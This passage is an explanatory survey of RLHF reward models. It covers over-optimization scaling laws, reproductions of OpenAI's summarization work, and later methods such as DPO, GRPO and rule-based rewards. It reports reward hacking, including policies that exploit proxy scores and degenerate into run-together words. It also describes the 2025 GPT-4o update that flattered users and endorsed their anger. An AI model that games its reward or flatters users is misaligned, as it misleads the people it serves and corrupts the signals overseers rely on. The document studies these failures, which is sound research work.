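More data also improved reward models of every size once they had about 2,000 comparisons, and larger models generally improved faster. With fewer comparisons, all of them barely beat chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after one pass, so both results favor collecting new labels over training longer.

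There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss hold up about equally well under optimization, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. If so, validation loss is a more useful guide for choosing between reward models than the 2020 failures might suggest, although researchers would still have to find the point where further optimization stops helping.

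A 6B policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2B one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and exploited the proxy to about the same extent. This somewhat eases the worry that OpenAI's 175B InstructGPT policy would be better than a smaller one at finding flaws in its 6B reward model. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and the largest InstructGPT was 29 times the size of the larger one.

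Ouyang and colleagues had included a KL penalty to limit over-optimization, but in Gao's runs it only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance from the starting policy. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without improving the gold score, so the gap between them widened. This suggests that stopping training early would have worked just as well. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings, and PPO already limits how far the policy moves in each update.

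The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages add up to

d (α − β log d + β log k)

With k stages, the gain over a single stage is βd log k, so four stages add about 1.4βd. This fits the 2017 results, in which labels collected during training prevented failures that labels collected at the start did not. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but didn't test it, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

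The study's main weakness is that its judge, the 6B reward model, is an imperfect substitute for people, with whatever bias toward long or hedged answers it learned from its labels. The experiments therefore measure how smaller networks diverge from the InstructGPT reward model, not how that model diverges from people or how far a policy could safely train against it. The smaller networks also share the judge's architecture, so they may make some of the same errors, which would make over-optimization look milder than it is with human judges. And because the judge always chose the answer with the higher score, the labels had none of the noise found in human data.

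### Later work on the same question

Quality also rises and then falls with methods other than PPO and models other than OpenAI's. Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues still found the same inverted U in these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), according to a review of the field by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). The review also cites work on averaging several reward models, one of the safeguards from 2017. According to the title of one of those papers, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

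Aouad and colleagues themselves took up a question that Gao's group had left open. Gao's constants changed smoothly with the reward model's size, but their dependence on the amount of data was less regular, so there was no rule for how far a policy should move given a certain number of comparisons. The 2026 paper starts from a deliberately simple model in which every possible answer has a quality drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain can't exceed

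σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Meanwhile, a budget of K nats allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of exp(K) answers. Whichever limit is lower determines the result. If the budget is well above log(pM), the policy is selecting more finely than the data can support, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

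So more data helps only a little. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by little more than a third.

In this model, comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas a neural network generalizes from the answers it has seen. The researchers therefore tested the prediction on real networks. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the judge and gave the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They recorded the highest gold score reached at any n.

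For the 0.6B proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data from that proxy don't distinguish it from √(log M). Tests on the two larger proxies favored √(log M). The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the judge's labels.

The finding of diminishing returns seems fairly secure, but the exact formula is less certain. The study used no human labels, and it selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training policies. It also used the gold score to locate each peak. Someone training a real policy doesn't have that score and would need fresh human judgments to notice that they had optimized past the peak.

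### When users supplied the reward

A well-known failure in a released product was OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on May 2, explains what went wrong.

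According to that account, OpenAI trained GPT-4o by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

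The episode is evidence that a reward can reflect real people's approval and still train behavior that is bad for them, which the InstructGPT tests could show only as a theoretical possibility. People may press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, and a trial that measures whether users like the model will tend to repeat the error, because it measures the same thing as the reward. The episode is weaker evidence about over-optimization in Gao's sense. OpenAI changed several things in one update, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no curve of score against quality, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

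It also doesn't show that InstructGPT's reward model had the same flaw. The model's labels came from contractors paid to follow written instructions, who mostly judged answers to other people's requests. They had little reason to reward an answer for flattering the person who asked.

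## Has the recipe been reproduced, and which of its choices survive?

Outsiders have matched the training curves of the 2019 experiments on style and rebuilt the 2020 summarization system from scratch. They can't rerun InstructGPT's reward model, because OpenAI's public repository contains neither the rankings nor the weights. Developers who train reward models on human preferences have largely kept the scalar head, the pairwise loss and the single pass through the data. Fewer have kept the value function. By GPT-4, OpenAI had also added rewards based on written rules.

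### What OpenAI released

| Work | Code | Trained models | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and robots (2017) | Reward predictor, example agent, web app for feedback | None listed | None listed |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Training of reward models and policies | Reward models and policies | Yes |
| Summaries (2020) | Running the models only | 1.3B supervised model, reward model and policy | 64,832 comparisons, plus evaluation data |
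| InstructGPT (2022) | None | None | None |

OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes the 2017 package, RL-Teacher, whose reward predictor plugs into any reinforcement learning agent. OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences* (2019) was the most complete release, since anyone could retrain the reward model on the original labels. But OpenAI had tested that code only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, while the published results came from the version with 774 million. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning*, one early user took up the approach for poetry, reasoning that a network can't learn what good poetry is by imitating a mix of good and terrible poems.

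Stiennon and colleagues released no training code in 2020, but their data are unusually detailed. Each record includes the two summaries being compared, the model that wrote each one, an anonymous labeler ID, and often the labeler's confidence and notes. Outsiders could therefore train their own reward models and study how individual labelers differ.

The repository for OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022) lists a model card, sample outputs on public benchmarks, and two sets of labeling instructions. One set is for judging toxic text, and the other is for the final evaluations, whose priorities differed from those behind the training data. The rankings are missing, so nobody outside OpenAI can check on the original data how badly a reward model overfits when the pairs are shuffled, or how unstable the 175B reward models were.

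This kind of secrecy has become normal. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data.

### Rebuilding the 2019 code

By 2023, OpenAI's 2019 code depended on outdated software and ran only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs. Some of the text data had also disappeared or become corrupted. Hugging Face researchers substituted similar datasets, ran the old code, and wrote a new version in PyTorch, a more modern library. On both style tasks, the two versions produced nearly identical learning curves, which is good evidence that the new code does what the old code did. The researchers collected no new human judgments, so they didn't retest whether people like the resulting text.

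The most surprising obstacle was the optimizer, Adam. It divides each update by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant, which stops the division from blowing up. PyTorch and OpenAI's software, TensorFlow, apply that constant at different points in the formula. With Adam's usual settings, the constant is in effect about 32 times smaller in PyTorch at the first step, so early updates are larger. After the first two rounds of policy training, the results were:

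| | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | Adam rewritten to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the previous policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens at which PPO's limit took effect | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest increase in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

The effect was small with the smallest GPT-2 model and larger with the 1.5B model, where KL divergence reached 17.5 nats in one run. A team could therefore copy every setting in the 2019 paper and still get a less stable system.

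Hugging Face did not try to fully reproduce the 2019 summarization results. One training run with OpenAI's code took almost four days and cost roughly $3,000, at $31 an hour. The reward went up, but the policy produced overfitted text instead of the selective copying that Ziegler and colleagues had reported.

### Rebuilding the summarization system

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Hugging Face and several partners, including the Montreal institute Mila, reproduced the 2020 summarization work using three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately for each stage and kept the best of several reward models. The reproduction team used a single learning rate throughout, trained each model size with four random seeds, and published the failures too.

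The table shows how often the reward models, which were trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, gave the higher score to the summary people preferred.

| Size | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% |

OpenAI's 6.7B reward model had scored between 62.3% and 70.8% on Reddit summaries, depending on which model wrote them, and 66.5% on news. The reproduction's figures fall in about the same range, though an exact comparison isn't possible because the test pairs differ. Its validation data contain 241 pairings of summary sources, compared with 47 in the training data, so the reward model often had to compare outputs from unfamiliar sources. Results varied widely between batches of labels. The 1B model was right 50.8% of the time on one batch, which is about chance, and 77.1% on another.

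The amount of training data is also uncertain. Stiennon and colleagues count 64,832 comparisons in their release, but the training split that Hugging Face used has 92,858, and it isn't clear why.

Accuracy also depended on how sure the labeler was. Hugging Face remarks that the reward models did unexpectedly well on comparisons with the lowest confidence values. This is probably a misreading of the scale. On OpenAI's nine-point scale, a 1 was as confident an answer as a 9, only in favor of the other summary. Read this way, the 6.9B model's results are what one would expect:

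| Labeler's answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

The reward model does well when people see a clear difference and only slightly better than guessing when they hardly see one.

### Small details that change the score

A reward model computes a score at each token of a text, but training adjusts only the last one. The others have no defined meaning, and in the reproduction they were almost always negative. In one example, the score was 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 one token earlier, −1.83 two tokens earlier and −4.87 at the first token. A program that reads the score from the wrong token can therefore give the policy a badly distorted reward without raising an error.

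Padding makes this mistake easy. To process texts of different lengths together, a program fills up the shorter ones with a padding token, and many programmers reuse the end marker as that token. A program that takes the score from the token just before the first padding token will then take it from the last word instead of the end marker. Reusing the end marker also harms the policy, because training code normally ignores padding. The language model then gets no training in when to stop and tends to keep generating text. Hugging Face recommends a separate padding token for this reason.

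The policy can also reach the length limit before it produces an end marker, which again leaves the score undefined. The reproduction gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, and its researchers suspect that OpenAI did the same. A reward of −1 was a clear penalty in 2019, but it isn't necessarily low under the 2020 convention for the zero point. In two of the reproduction's published examples, summaries from a 1B supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0 on the 6.9B reward model. If such scores are typical, a policy trained on that reward model would at first get a higher reward by leaving its summaries unfinished.

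The scalar head's random starting weights matter less, but their size follows a rule. If a network's internal representation has d entries, the weights have a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). With entries of size about 1, the variance of the first scores is then

d × 1/(d + 1) ≈ 1

so the scores start with a spread of about 1 however wide the network is. Stiennon and colleagues print the distribution as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), which Hugging Face calls a typo because the code has a square root. The two agree, however, if the second number in the paper is a variance, as is usual in statistics. Someone who took it for a standard deviation would start a network of width 1,280 with scores about 36 times too small.

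### How good the reproduced policies were

GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human references almost 80% of the time. OpenAI's 6.7B policy had won about 70% of the time, but people were the judges, so the difference isn't evidence of a better policy. GPT-3.5 also favored the new policies more when their summaries were longer, but they beat the supervised models at every length. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies also beat the 1.3B policy that OpenAI had released.

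Policies trained with reward whitening, which rescales the rewards within each batch, won less often than policies trained without it, but they also wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, the difference in quality disappeared, so raw win rates can be misleading.

Two of the 1B runs failed. They ended about 50 and 85 nats from their supervised models, and GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20% of the time, although their penalized reward was higher than the successful runs'. The policies had begun to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". OpenAI's 1.3B policy, trained with the same KL penalty of 0.05, ended only 18 nats from its supervised model. The recipe can evidently work without much tuning, but it is unreliable at small sizes, and OpenAI's practice of selecting the best reward model may have hidden some of this unreliability.

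### Which choices later developers kept

Later developers have mostly kept the scalar head and the pairwise loss. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta started from the weights of their chat model and, as OpenAI had done, replaced the last layer with a single output. They added a term to the pairwise loss that pushes the two scores further apart when the labeler saw a larger difference. They made only one pass through the data because longer training could overfit. Wang's group still used the pairwise loss in 2025.

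The main challenge to a separate reward model has been direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment method that treats the policy as its own reward model, with the score

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where ρ is the starting model. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely. Putting this score into the pairwise loss gives a loss for the policy, so DPO needs no scalar head, no value function and no sampling during training. Hugging Face trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three sizes, DPO's implied scores predicted human choices less accurately than the scalar reward model did. The researchers suggest that a scalar head can change a score by adjusting one layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens. That is a reason to keep the scalar head when the goal is to score text, though it doesn't show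 which method trains the better policy.

Long rankings have been less popular than pairs. Llama 2's labelers chose between two answers. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's labelers sometimes also edited the better answer, which produced a ranking of three. Meta placed the prompt and all its answers in one sequence, so the network processed the prompt only once, whereas InstructGPT's grouping still processed it again for every answer.

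Whether the reward model should be smaller than the policy depends on how developers use it. The extra compute a large reward model needs matters less in rejection sampling, where its scores only select good answers for further supervised training, than in PPO. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents rejection sampling as a natural step before full reinforcement learning. Wang tested a 72B reward model on a 7B chatbot's answers, reversing InstructGPT's pairing of a small reward model with a larger policy.

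Because PPO quickly becomes hard to implement and scale, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) built trlX, an open-source library for training models of more than 70 billion parameters. The 2024 reproduction kept the value function and initialized it from the reward model, as OpenAI had. With 6.9B-parameter networks on eight H100 GPUs, it had to move the frozen reward model and the frozen copy of the starting policy from GPU memory to the computer's main memory.

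Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, 0.5 and −1.0, the average is 0.275 and the standard deviation is about 0.80, so their advantages are 1.16, 0.16, 0.28 and −1.60. Training makes the first three more likely and the last one less likely.

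This baseline suits a reward model trained on comparisons. The pairwise loss leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt, and subtracting the group's average removes it. GRPO also saves memory by dropping the value function. For InstructGPT's 1.3B policy, the 6B value function would have taken almost three quarters of the memory in the earlier estimate. Dropping it would also avoid OpenAI's worry about starting a value function from an unstable 175B reward model. However, GRPO needs several sampled answers for each prompt.

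### What OpenAI disclosed after InstructGPT

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes rule-based reward models, which supplement the learned reward. These are copies of GPT-4 that use a written rubric to sort the policy's answers into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style or an answer with disallowed content. Based on these classifications, the policy received extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

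Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI developed the idea in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). A language model judges whether simple statements about an answer are true, for example that it contains an apology or that it lectures the user. The system then adds a weighted sum of these judgments to an ordinary reward model's score:

total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the judge's probability that one statement is true, and the researchers fit the weights w to a small set of examples. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that penalizes both unsafe answers and needless refusals, while a baseline trained on human feedback scored 91.7. The policy still receives a single number, but people can read and edit part of what goes into it.

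*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a further step for OpenAI's reasoning models, in which a judge model grades the answer against the relevant safety policy and the grade serves as a reward. For GPT-5, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing however helpful it is.

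The scalar score may also have outlasted InstructGPT. According to Hugging Face, the researcher Andrej Karpathy has mentioned that OpenAI's newer GPT systems read the reward at a special token reserved for it. He said this before the reproduction was published in March 2024.

None of the four OpenAI documents states how many parameters the reward model has. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update names several reward signals but doesn't describe the networks that compute them. The InstructGPT paper records how OpenAI trained one system in 2022 and is not evidence of how the company trains reward models for its current systems.

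### The dispute over learned scores

DeepSeek argued most directly against learned scores in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics and programming, its researchers rewarded the policy when an automated check found that the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests. They avoided neural reward models at this stage because the policy can exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process. A check against a known answer has no learned errors to exploit, but it can still reward a correct answer with faulty reasoning, and code may pass tests that miss its bugs.

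Mu and colleagues defend written rules on the different grounds that labelers fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. When OpenAI collected answers to requests about self-harm, some labelers favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries. To correct such a preference in a learned reward, a company has to revise its instructions and collect new comparisons. With rules, it can change a statement or a weight. But a language model still has to apply the rules, and it can misjudge an answer too.

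A learned score works for tasks that have no checkable answer and for qualities that are hard to put into rules, such as whether a story is moving. It also takes little compute to use, because a scalar reward model scores a finished answer in one pass, while a judge that reasons in writing has to generate text token by token for every answer. Training is simple because the pairwise loss turns each comparison directly into a gradient.

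DeepSeek's researchers accepted part of this argument. In the last stage of training R1, they kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, programming and logic, but used learned reward models for general requests to capture subtler human preferences.
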